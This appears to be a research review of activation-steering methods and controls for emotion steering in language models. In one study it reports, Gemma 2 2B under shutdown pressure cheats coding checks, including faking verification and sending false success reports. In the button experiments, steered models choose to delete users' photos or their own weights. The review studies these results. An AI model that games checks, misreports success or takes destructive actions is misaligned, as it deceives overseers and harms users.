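Steering research commonly assumes that doubling a vector's strength doubles the amount of the concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both in ordinary language models. Hewitt used gradient descent, which improves a vector through many small adjustments, to find a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. He also found two vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

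One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt optimised them to have strange effects, whereas a difference of means summarises how real texts differ. Hewitt sees no reason to call differences of means more natural, because averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too. Optimised vectors also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites critics to propose a formal definition of naturalness that excludes his examples, and accepts that one may exist and that some directions may behave linearly.

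His experiments show that the effect of a direction can change completely with strength, but not how often this happens with vectors that weren't designed to do it. Emotion researchers therefore can't assume that an effect they find at one strength will hold at another. For example, showing that a vector produces despair at high strength doesn't establish that it represents mild sadness at low strength.

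One could call steering natural if steered activations stay about as close to ordinary activations as ordinary activations are to one another. Applying this definition to Hewitt's four steering strengths would show whether the changes in meaning happen within the normal range or only outside it.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* also questions the link between steering and natural representations. If a steering vector encodes a concept, decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder should recover the features for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the right features appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly above chance. So a vector can change behaviour without resembling the features that the autoencoder associates with the concept. But the mismatch may come from the autoencoder. Its feature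 labels can be wrong, as the search for pain features showed, and it was trained to reconstruct complete activations rather than differences between them.

### Interventions through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an intervention can work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. They studied subspace patching, which copies only one direction's worth of an activation from one run into another:

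h′ = h + (p_source − p) v

Here v has length 1, p is the current projection onto v, and p_source is the projection in the other run.

They illustrate the problem with a network that just copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state has three entries, (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first entry follows the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. The third does the actual work. Suppose the network receives the input 1 and a researcher copies information from a run with the input 5:

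| Intervention | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Copy the whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Copy the third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Copy along the sum of the first two entries | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Neither of the first two entries carries the input to the output, but the last intervention makes it look as if they do. The disconnected entry differs between the two inputs, and the patch spreads this difference into the dormant entry, which then changes the output.

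Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something to another person, so the right answer is "Mary". They trained a direction to carry information about the order of the names and tested it in one MLP layer, a component that processes each token separately. The layer's 3,072 hidden entries produce only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. They also tested a direction in the residual stream:

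| What they copied | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but copying one direction within that layer removed almost half of the preference. Most of this reduction disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, even though that part has no effect by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions are less prone to the illusion.

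Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to the third entry of the small network, which plainly produces the network's output. Without its disconnected part, that direction keeps only 20 percent of its effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test can therefore reject a correct explanation. They also see no reason to expect natural variation to avoid disconnected dimensions, so they regard the findings as facts about how networks represent information.

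They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The model gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right, and the direction flips 4.2 percent of its predictions, which looks to them like a failure to find anything. The measure of preference can fall by half while the probability of the right answer barely changes, from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. They argued that several components usually share a signal, so three components with effects this large could together change the answer.

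Wu and colleagues are right that the test can give false alarms, but in their reply they don't explain why one direction should have a large effect when copying the whole layer has none. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two real pathways could cancel each other out across a whole layer, though they think this is unlikely to happen widely enough to account for their results.

In the small network, an intervention can also leave the natural range without being misleading. No input produces (1, 0, 5) or (3, 2, 1), but (1, 0, 5) changes the entry that normally carries the signal, while (3, 2, 1) uses an entry that never carries it.

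Emotion steering is less prone to this problem than patching with trained directions, because it usually takes place in the residual stream and because a difference of means is small in a dormant entry. In the small network, the difference between the two natural states is (4, 0, 4), and adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives exactly the natural state (5, 0, 5). A vector found by optimisation can be large in a dormant entry, because optimisation can use any entry that changes the output.

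A difference of means can still contain a small component that causes trouble in steering. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions of high curvature, where the effect of steering changes most abruptly as the vector changes. These directions made up at most about 5 percent of a steering vector's squared length, since the vector kept a cosine above 0.974 with the original after they were removed. Yet removing them reduced the curvature along the vector by a median factor of 4, and by up to 12. Steering along the sharp directions alone moved 53 to 100 percent of examples the wrong way. Strengthening an emotion vector also strengthens any such component, so one that hardly matters at a steering strength of 1 percent could dominate the behaviour at 60 percent.

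### Methods that keep steering closer to natural states

Several steering methods from 2026 try to move activations along the paths they take naturally. These methods treat the ordinary activations for a concept as lying on a curve or curved surface, called a manifold, within the full activation space. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering moves activations further from the manifold, and that the model loses capability as this distance grows.

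*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) illustrates the risk of steering in a straight line. The model's predictions initially formed a bell curve around 300 with a standard deviation of 100. Steering it towards the state for a bell curve around 700 should pass through a similar one around 500. Steering in a straight line, using a difference of means, moved the average to 500 but made the predictions much too spread out. Steering along a curve fitted to the model's internal states kept the standard deviation close to 100. By analogy, steering a model halfway from calm to fury might put it in a state that no text about irritation produces.

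*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the fitted manifold gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line did. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold from unlabeled data. It scores a path by adding up how far the model's output probabilities are from plausible ones along the way, so a path with a good endpoint can still score badly.

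Other methods constrain the size of the change or the path it takes. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes SphericalSteer, which rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length, and ODESteer, which takes many small steps and can change direction between them. Even when the length stays constant, the score along the steered direction can still be extreme. In the earlier example, adding 60 units at right angles to the activation and shrinking the result back to a length of 100 leaves a score of 51 along the anger direction, which is more than 25 standard deviations from the average.

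Manifolds are easier to fit and check for days and numbers, which have a known order, than for emotions, which have no agreed order. Choi and Weber nevertheless found a modest curve in how two models arrange emotions, though a straight line is still a good approximation. Neutral text lies near the bottom of a V, with pleasant and unpleasant emotions along its arms. Their map shows how easily a probe can tell pairs of emotions apart, so it is only indirect evidence about where the activations lie. If the curve is real, short steps in a straight line probably stay close to states the model reaches on its own, while a long step from joy to anger crosses the gap between the arms.

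Following a manifold doesn't remove confounds such as text length, because the fitted path includes every systematic difference between the calm and angry texts.

### Checking whether a steered state is natural

The simplest check is to plot the steered activations' scores along the direction beside those of real texts. The comparison should use the same layer and kind of token, and include texts that strongly convey the emotion. Researchers can then choose the dose from the natural range. Instead of adding the same vector everywhere, they can set each activation's score to a target t, such as the average for furious texts:

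h′ = h + (t − score) v / ‖v‖

This pushes a calm text further than one that is already angry. Researchers should also check the scores at later layers, because those layers may amplify the change.

A normal score along one direction doesn't guarantee a normal activation. Suppose two entries each have a standard deviation of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An activation 2 above average on both is fairly ordinary. One that is 2 above on the first and 2 below on the second is very unusual, although each entry alone is within range. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

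D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.9, the first activation is at a distance of 2.1 and the second at 8.9. Calculating this distance for activations with thousands of entries requires far more activations than entries. Researchers can instead measure how far a steered activation is from the nearest ordinary ones, and find out what distance is normal by making the same measurement on unsteered activations from new texts.

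Researchers should also look for the lowest steering strength that works, since weaker steering is less likely to push a model outside its natural range. Tagliabue and colleagues commit to using the lowest intensity that produces a measurable response when possible, out of concern for the models' possible welfare. They describe the strength they used in the button task as the upper edge of the range in which choices were coherent and didn't depend on position. Testing several strengths between 0.5 and 1 would show where the effect begins.

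Transplanting a complete activation from a real text avoids creating an artificial state at that point, as copying the whole state did in the small network, but the combination of that activation with the rest of the new text may still be unusual. A transplant also carries over the topic and wording, so researchers should compare transplants from an emotional scene with transplants from its matched neutral version. If steering changes behaviour but transplants from intensely emotional texts never do, the steered state probably has an effect that the natural one doesn't.

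Researchers should test removing a direction as well as adding it, but removal can also create unnatural states. If a model's activations on ordinary texts average 40 along a direction, with a standard deviation of 2, setting that value to 0 puts them 20 standard deviations below the average. Replacing the value with the average for neutral texts avoids this.

Removing a direction doesn't rule out a dormant pathway either. In the small network, removing the misleading direction from (5, 0, 5) leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0, as it does after removing the third entry. Removing only the first entry or only the second doesn't change the output. Researchers therefore need to test the parts of a direction as well as the whole, especially if they found it by optimisation.

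## How can an effect on behaviour be traced to emotion rather than to any disturbance?

Suppose that a model normally refuses 10 percent of a set of requests, and that steering it towards anger raises the figure to 40 percent. Even if the steered activations stay within the natural range, anger is only one possible cause. Researchers can test the alternatives by comparing the result with no steering and with other vectors of the same length:

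| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No steering | The model refuses this often anyway |
| Random directions | Any change of this size has the effect |
| Meaningful directions without emotion, such as formal against casual writing | Any change along a direction the model uses has the effect |
| Neighbouring emotions, such as fear or disgust | Any unpleasant or intense emotion has the effect |

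Each control shares more with anger than the one above it, so anger's effect is usually less likely to exceed the control's. The answer is often a matter of degree. If anger raises refusals from 10 to 40 percent, while random directions raise them to 20 and disgust to 35, then a general disturbance could account for 10 of anger's 30 extra points, and anger exceeds disgust by only 5 points.

Reversing the vector is another easy check. Suppose that steering at strength s changes behaviour by as + bs², where the first term changes sign when the vector is reversed and the second, a disturbance, stays the same. Adding the vector gives as + bs² and subtracting it gives −as + bs². Half the difference between the two is the first term alone, because the disturbance cancels. Khan and colleagues calculated their steering effects this way.

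### Why equal rank is not equal disturbance

Random controls are harder to match when researchers remove directions instead of adding them. Khan and colleagues showed this with two Qwen models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They derived eight emotion directions from labelled Reddit comments, then trained a classifier to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative from its scores on those directions alone. Accuracy was 88.66 percent with the smaller model and 90.70 percent with the larger, compared with 53 and 54 percent using seven random dimensions and 91.70 and 93.46 percent using the whole activation. On film reviews, the emotion scores gave accuracies of 81.88 and 79.13 percent.

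To test whether the models themselves use this information, the team removed the emotion subspace, which contains every combination of the eight directions, while the models judged 600 tweets. The subspace has seven dimensions because the eight directions sum to zero. Removing it lowered accuracy by 9.33 and 9.67 points, while removing random seven-dimensional subspaces lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

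Comparing the removal of the emotion subspace with the removal of a random one is unfair, because removing the emotion subspace changes the activations much more. The smaller model's activations have 896 dimensions, so a random subspace of rank seven contains on average 7/896, or 0.78 percent, of an activation's squared length. The emotion subspace contained 4.66 percent, because it was built from real activations, which are concentrated along a few axes. In the larger model, the emotion subspace contained about 23 times as much as a random one.

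Khan and colleagues corrected for this by removing only a fraction β of the emotional part:

h′ = h − β × (the part of h in the emotion subspace)

The squared length of the change, which they call its energy, is then β² times that of the emotional part. Matching an average of 0.77 percent for random removal in the smaller model requires

β ≈ √(0.77 / 4.66) ≈ 0.41

For the larger model, β is about 0.21. The team found the exact value separately for each tweet, without using the sentiment labels.

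| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of full emotion removal | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Energy of full random removal | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Accuracy lost, full emotion removal | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Accuracy lost, emotion removal at matched energy | 3.17 points | 1.56 points |
| Accuracy lost, random removal | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Excess loss at matched energy | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

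Matching reduced the excess loss from 8.55 to 2.39 points in the smaller model and from 9.21 to 1.10 in the larger. But it also weakened the test, because it left about 59 percent of the emotional part in place in the smaller model and 79 percent in the larger. A complementary test would still remove all of the emotional part and enlarge the random subspaces to match its energy, which would take about 42 random dimensions in the smaller model and 166 in the larger.

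The effect was weaker on film reviews, where the excess losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points and no result survived correction for multiple comparisons. On tweets, only the smaller model's results passed every such check. The team chose this comparison after looking at the tweet sample and treats both analyses as exploratory.

Even the result on tweets doesn't show that the models use emotion to judge sentiment. The emotion subspace contained 41 to 67 percent of the squared length of a direction built directly from positive and negative texts, whereas random subspaces contained about 1 percent or less. Removing the emotion subspace therefore removes much of the sentiment information, which should impair sentiment judgements whether or not the models represent anything more specific, such as gratitude or disgust. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not found a uniquely emotional mechanism.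 To look for one, researchers could remove the sentiment direction first and then measure whether removing the rest of the emotion subspace impairs the judgements further.

The emotion scores also had limited practical value. On tweets, a classifier that combined them with the model's own preference for "positive" or "negative" beat one using the preference alone by 6.26 and 1.55 points. When the trained classifiers were applied to 20,000 Amazon reviews, the effect of including the emotion scores ranged from a gain of 1.58 points to a loss of 0.30.

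Other removal studies have used weaker matching. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a valence axis lowered three language models' sentiment accuracy by 5 to 37 points, while removing random directions "of equal norm" lowered it by at most 0.88 points. But equal norms don't make the removals equal in size, because the length of the vector that marks a direction doesn't affect how much of the activation its removal deletes. Removing the valence axis may therefore have deleted far more of the activation than removing the random directions did.

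*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar test on models that process images as well as text. Removing the span of six emotion vectors lowered the accuracy of emotion recognition, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension made little difference. This comparison has the same weakness as Khan and colleagues' first one. The models also kept some of their ability to recognise emotion, so the six vectors don't contain all the information that supports it.

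### Meaningful directions without emotion

As the worked example with anger and length showed, random controls can't identify which part of a vector causes an effect. Khan and colleagues' steering results show how much stricter a meaningful control can be. They steered with three directions, each 5 percent as long as the activation, and measured the change in the preference for "positive" over "negative":

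| Direction | Tweets, smaller model | Tweets, larger model | Film reviews, smaller model | Film reviews, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant to pleasant emotions, raw | 0.112 | 0.276 | 0.101 | 0.342 |
| The same, cleaned | 0.393 | 1.214 | 0.799 | 1.208 |
| Negative to positive texts | 0.398 | 1.305 | 1.185 | 2.326 |
| Strongest of 50 random directions | 0.187 | 0.590 | 0.219 | 0.473 |

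Unlike the cleaned emotion direction, the raw one never beat the strongest random direction, so even the result of the random control depends on whether the researcher removes neutral components. The direction built from positive and negative texts, without emotion labels, had the largest effect throughout. The cleaned direction's effect is therefore real, but a general representation of sentiment would explain it just as well.

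*Emotion steering moves cheat* offers a less closely related comparison. In its coding tasks, Gemma 2 2B has failed seven times and faces shutdown if its eighth attempt fails, but it can take a forbidden shortcut. The researcher steered it towards and away from a combination of "calm" and "confident", with 50 runs per condition, and an AI judge decided whether it had cheated:

| Shortcut | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
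|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that marks the solution as verified | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy a cached answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Send a false success report to a server | Not tested | 56% | 43% |

On the first task, reversing the vector reversed the effect, as expected if calm confidence encourages cheating. On the second, cheating fell from 46 percent to 8 percent in one direction and 0 in the other, which looks more like a disturbance. The exact rates are uncertain because two AI judges agreed only moderately about what counted as cheating, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops.

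The researcher also built an "authorization" direction from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents acting with or without permission, and removed its component along "calm". Steering with this direction changed the cheating rate in seven of nine combinations of task and wording, by 14 to 52 percentage points between the negative and positive settings. In the most responsive combination, the model cheated in 20 percent of runs with the direction subtracted, 65 percent without steering and 72 percent with it added. Steering did not disrupt a harmless task at any setting.

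A large effect on cheating therefore doesn't show that a direction is emotional. But the authorization result doesn't rule out the emotional explanation either, since a model might cheat more for either reason, and permission obviously influences whether someone takes a forbidden shortcut. To test whether any meaningful direction would have this effect, a better control would be a direction unrelated to the decision, such as the difference between stories set in spring and in autumn.

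The two influences also weren't cleanly separate, which shows that vectors at right angles don't necessarily have independent effects. The authorization direction was at right angles to "calm", yet steering with it shifted the activations of the model's responses along "calm" by about half as much as along the authorization direction itself. The researcher suggests that steering may have changed the text the model wrote, which then registered as calmer.

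The same study includes a clear case of disturbance. The researcher identified a sparse autoencoder feature associated with cheating, then removed it in some runs and amplified it in others. Both interventions raised cheating by about 25 points. If the feature simply promoted cheating, removing it should have reduced cheating. The researcher concludes that both interventions disrupted the model's deliberation. This feature was chosen for its link to cheating, but emotion features should also be tested by both removing and amplifying them.

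How much stricter a meaningful control is than a random one may depend on the model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. In Llama, the task's own direction was selectively effective. In Qwen, it produced 54 percent of a reference effect, but three other structured directions of equal size produced 61 to 67 percent, and random ones only about 18 percent. With only random controls, the Qwen direction would have seemed specific to its task. However, each model was tested on only one task, so the contrast may be due to the tasks instead of the models.

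Shih and colleagues also applied a stricter test of whether an intervention changes what a model computes from. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then edited the state inside the activations without changing the text. The model's next answer followed correctly from the edited state and the next move on 80 percent of test items in one version of the task and 91 percent in another. Random edits of equal rank produced the correct answer about 2 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not simply promoted one answer.

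Emotions don't follow such exact rules, but a similar test is possible. If steering makes a model fearful, the model should favour the safer of two options, and its choice should change when the other option becomes the safer one. A vector that only promotes a particular answer would fail this test.

### Neighbouring emotions

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* shows why random directions cannot establish which emotion a vector produces. The study steered Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time, using directions built from 800 recordings of each emotion. Moshi read neutral sentences aloud, and a separate speech classifier scored the emotion in its voice. Because the words were fixed, any change in the score had to come from the delivery.

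| Steering | Probability of the requested emotion | Probability of "happy" | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.18 | 25% |
| Four random directions | – | 0.16 to 0.24 | 21 to 29% |
| Angry | 0.18 | 0.33 | 32% |
| Happy | 0.48 | 0.48 | 62% |
| Sad | 0.65 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Surprised | 0.14 | 0.46 | 72% |

Four random directions are too few for a rank test, but they barely changed the voice, while the emotion directions changed it greatly. Only the sad and happy directions made the requested emotion the most likely one. When speech was steered towards anger or surprise, the classifier gave "happy" a higher probability than the requested emotion. Because the probability of "angry" was only 0.001 without steering, a study that tracked that score alone could still have reported success.

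The directions for anger, happiness and surprise share a large component, which presumably reflects high arousal. Removing half of it raised the probability of "angry" to 0.29 and lowered that of "happy" to 0.16, but removing all of it reduced "angry" to 0.02. The shared component therefore caused confusion between emotions but also helped make the speech sound angry. The same correction failed for surprise at every setting.

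Moshi's voice is also part of the problem. When Moshi reproduced real angry recordings without any steering, the classifier's average score for anger fell from 0.79 to 0.32. The study relied on the classifier alone and had no human listeners. The word errors also show that vectors of equal length don't disturb speech equally, which is another problem with the random control. Most of the emotion vectors reduced intelligibility much more than the random ones did.

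Researchers can apply the same test to text. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and had them choose a label for their current state from six emotions and "neutral". Steering succeeded only if the target label became the most probable. Across strengths from 1 to 80, it succeeded in up to 29 of 88 layers each for anger and happiness, but in at most 7 each for fear and disgust, and at most 6 for surprise.

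This comparison is useful even though self-reports are weak evidence. Lin and colleagues then steered models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and bargaining over money. Emotion vectors changed the models' choices, but often unstably and in ways that didn't match human behaviour. If steering towards fear rarely makes "fear" the leading label, it is hard to attribute a changed choice under that vector to fear. In the games, however, they steered the middle third of the layers at once, which may have worked better than steering a single layer.

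### The button experiments

Tagliabue and colleagues ran the most extensive comparisons, using their pain direction in three Qwen 2.5 chat models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each trial, a model read what two buttons did and replied to a short conversation by naming one of them. The researchers gave the buttons neutral names, such as "violet" and "yellow", and varied their order.

The original aim was to test whether a steered model would seek relief. The model could press a button described as relieving its pain, sometimes with a bad side effect, or one that did nothing. When relief meant deleting a user's poems and family photos, the 32B model pressed the relief button first in 55 percent of trials with the pain vector, 15 percent with random vectors and none without steering. The 72B model's rates were 71, 33 and 0 percent. The 7B model's 49 percent with the pain vector is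 less striking because it already chose the harmful option in 27 percent of unsteered trials.

The models' repeated button presses depended on whether any vector was active, so they aren't good evidence that the models responded to relief from pain. On the harmful options, the two larger models pressed the same button again in 24 to 72 percent of trials if the first press had switched off the pain vector, and in 88 to 97 percent if it had secretly changed nothing. Random vectors produced nearly the same gap in the 32B model, at 52 points compared with 58 for pain. The steered 32B model was also less likely than the unsteered one to press a free relief button, at 56 percent compared with 86.

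The promise of relief turned out to be unnecessary for the harmful choices too. In follow-up tests, the researchers removed it and varied both the vector and the alternative. These are the rates at which the 32B model, except where noted, chose the harmful option:

| Harmful option and alternative | Unsteered | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
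| The same choice, 72B model | 0% | 11% | 22% | 54% | 51% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

In choices about deleting photos or weights, steering with the pain vector produced the harmful option in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent without steering. When the alternative was deleting spam, both options were deletions, so a general tendency to choose deletion, or any action that has an effect, cannot explain the choice.

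Random directions vary a lot, so it matters how many the researchers tried. For the buttons that promised relief, the first analysis pooled ten random directions and compared them with the pain direction in each scenario, which gave p-values as low as 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Those values are evidence that the pain direction differed from the average of those ten, but not that it was unusual among directions in general. The team later tested 100 more random directions individually on the 32B model, and 22 of them produced at least as many harmful choices across the five buttons as the pain direction did. The rank test described earlier gives p = 23/101, or about 0.23.

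The results without the promise of relief are stronger. In four such comparisons, a typical random direction led to the harmful choice in 5 to 21 percent of trials, while the pain vector did so in 76 to 94 percent. At most 5 of the 100 random directions matched the pain vector in any one comparison, so the p-value for each is no more than about 0.06. The pain vector is therefore unusually effective, but a few random directions have equally large effects.

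Among the other emotions, sadness is the strongest alternative explanation to pain. In the 72B model, sadness had at least as strong an effect as pain when the alternative was to do nothing. In the 32B model, its effect was much weaker than pain's when the alternative was a harmless action, at 10 percent against pain's 83 percent for the photos. Tagliabue and colleagues take this as evidence that pain and sadness are related but distinguishable.

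Another possibility is that the sadness vector may do the same thing as the pain vector, only more weakly. Across ten choices without the lamp, its effects were close to a scaled-down version of pain's, and the two directions overlap. Vectors of equal length can differ in how strongly they affect behaviour, so the researchers could increase the sadness vector until it matches pain on the choice between deleting photos and doing nothing, then repeat the choice with the lamp. If sadness still rarely led to deletion, a difference in strength would no longer be a good explanation.

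### Intact knowledge and a one-sided answer

A model too disrupted to understand the buttons might choose badly without any change in what it prefers. To check for this, the team tested the 32B model's factual knowledge. Steered with the pain vector, it answered 69 percent of questions correctly, compared with 68.5 percent unsteered, a difference of one answer in 200. It also answered 99.6 percent of simple two-option questions correctly.

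This rules out a general collapse in the 32B model, but not a narrower disturbance. A random vector also left factual accuracy at 69 percent, yet random vectors raised the rates of most of the harmful choices by 8 percentage points or more. The factual test evidently doesn't detect whatever these vectors disrupt. The 72B model's accuracy on the simple questions fell from 100 to 76.5 percent, so general confusion could explain some of its harmful choices.

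The researchers also found a problem in the 32B model using a different check. They asked it to name the "better" button to press and, separately, the "worse" one. Without steering, it always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. With the pain vector, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52 percent of prompts, but it never reversed its judgement by calling the harmful button better and the harmless one worse.

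A model that had come to prefer harm should have given opposite answers to the two questions. The changed question should have changed the answer, like the changed move in the experiment by Shih and colleagues. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore don't interpret the choices as an explicit preference for harm.

The vector may instead draw the model towards whichever description best matches the vector's content. The option to delete beloved photos describes loss, as do many of the sentences used to build the vector. This could also explain why the vector didn't make the model lie or agree with false claims, since those options don't describe loss. Researchers could test the idea with a button that "protects the user's photos from permanent deletion". If the pain vector made the model choose that button too, the content of the description would be a better explanation than a willingness to cause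 harm.

### Fine-tuning and the choice of model

The researchers fine-tuned all three models before the button experiments because the released 32B model answered every question about its own state by denying that it had feelings, and the released 72B model pressed a button in only about one trial in ten. The 1,684 training examples discouraged such denials and did not mention buttons or pain.

Every condition used the same fine-tuned models, so the training alone cannot explain why pain and random vectors had different effects. But it could have made the models more responsive to the pain vector, for example by teaching them to treat descriptions of inner states as relevant to their answers. In the main run, the gap between pain and random vectors was 62 points on the choice between deleting photos and doing nothing. Two further fine-tuning runs gave gaps of 59 and 47 points, so the effect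 isn't specific to one run, although it may depend on this kind of training. Running the choices that don't mention relief on a released model would help test this, because the model wouldn't have to discuss its feelings to answer.

All three models also come from the Qwen 2.5 family. Steering produced distress in 25 models from five families, but this doesn't show whether the harmful choices generalise, because writing about worthlessness and choosing to delete photos are different behaviours. Shih and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama on other tasks, and their results suggest that specificity could differ between families. Tagliabue and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the harmful choices in models outside the Qwen family.

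### Causal, specific or neither

An intervention has a causal effect if it changes behaviour compared with leaving the model alone. The effect is specific if comparable interventions change the behaviour much less. The evidence for specificity is only as strong as the closest alternative tested.

| Result | Causal effect? | Specific effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, removal on tweets | Yes | More than random removal, most clearly in the smaller model; not shown to be emotional |
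| Khan and colleagues, removal on film reviews | Small drops | No reliable excess over random removal |
| *Emotion steering moves cheat*, marking the solution as verified | Yes | Not shown; authorization also changes cheating |
| *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, sadness | Yes | Yes, among the four emotions tested |
| *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, anger and surprise | Yes | No, the speech sounds happier than requested |
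| Tagliabue and colleagues, harmful choices in the 32B model | Yes | More than fear and most random directions; more than sadness mainly against harmless actions |
| Tagliabue and colleagues, harmful choices in the 72B model | Yes | No, sadness has as large an effect |
| Tagliabue and colleagues, pressing again for relief | Yes, steering matters | No, random vectors do nearly the same |

Tagliabue and colleagues tested whether models rely on the pain direction when they are not being steered. They removed the direction while 25 models responded to hostile conversations, and 24 of them responded much as before. The instruct version of Gemma 2 2B instead began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. It did so in 17 of 100 replies with the main pain direction removed and 26 with both pain directions removed, but in none with the fear direction, the negative-emotion direction or a random direction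 removed.

The null result in the other models is weak evidence that they don't use the direction, because their ordinary replies showed little distress for removal to reduce. A better test would start with a behaviour that painful situations reliably change without steering. It would then measure whether removing the direction weakens that change more than removing sadness or an energy-matched random subspace does.
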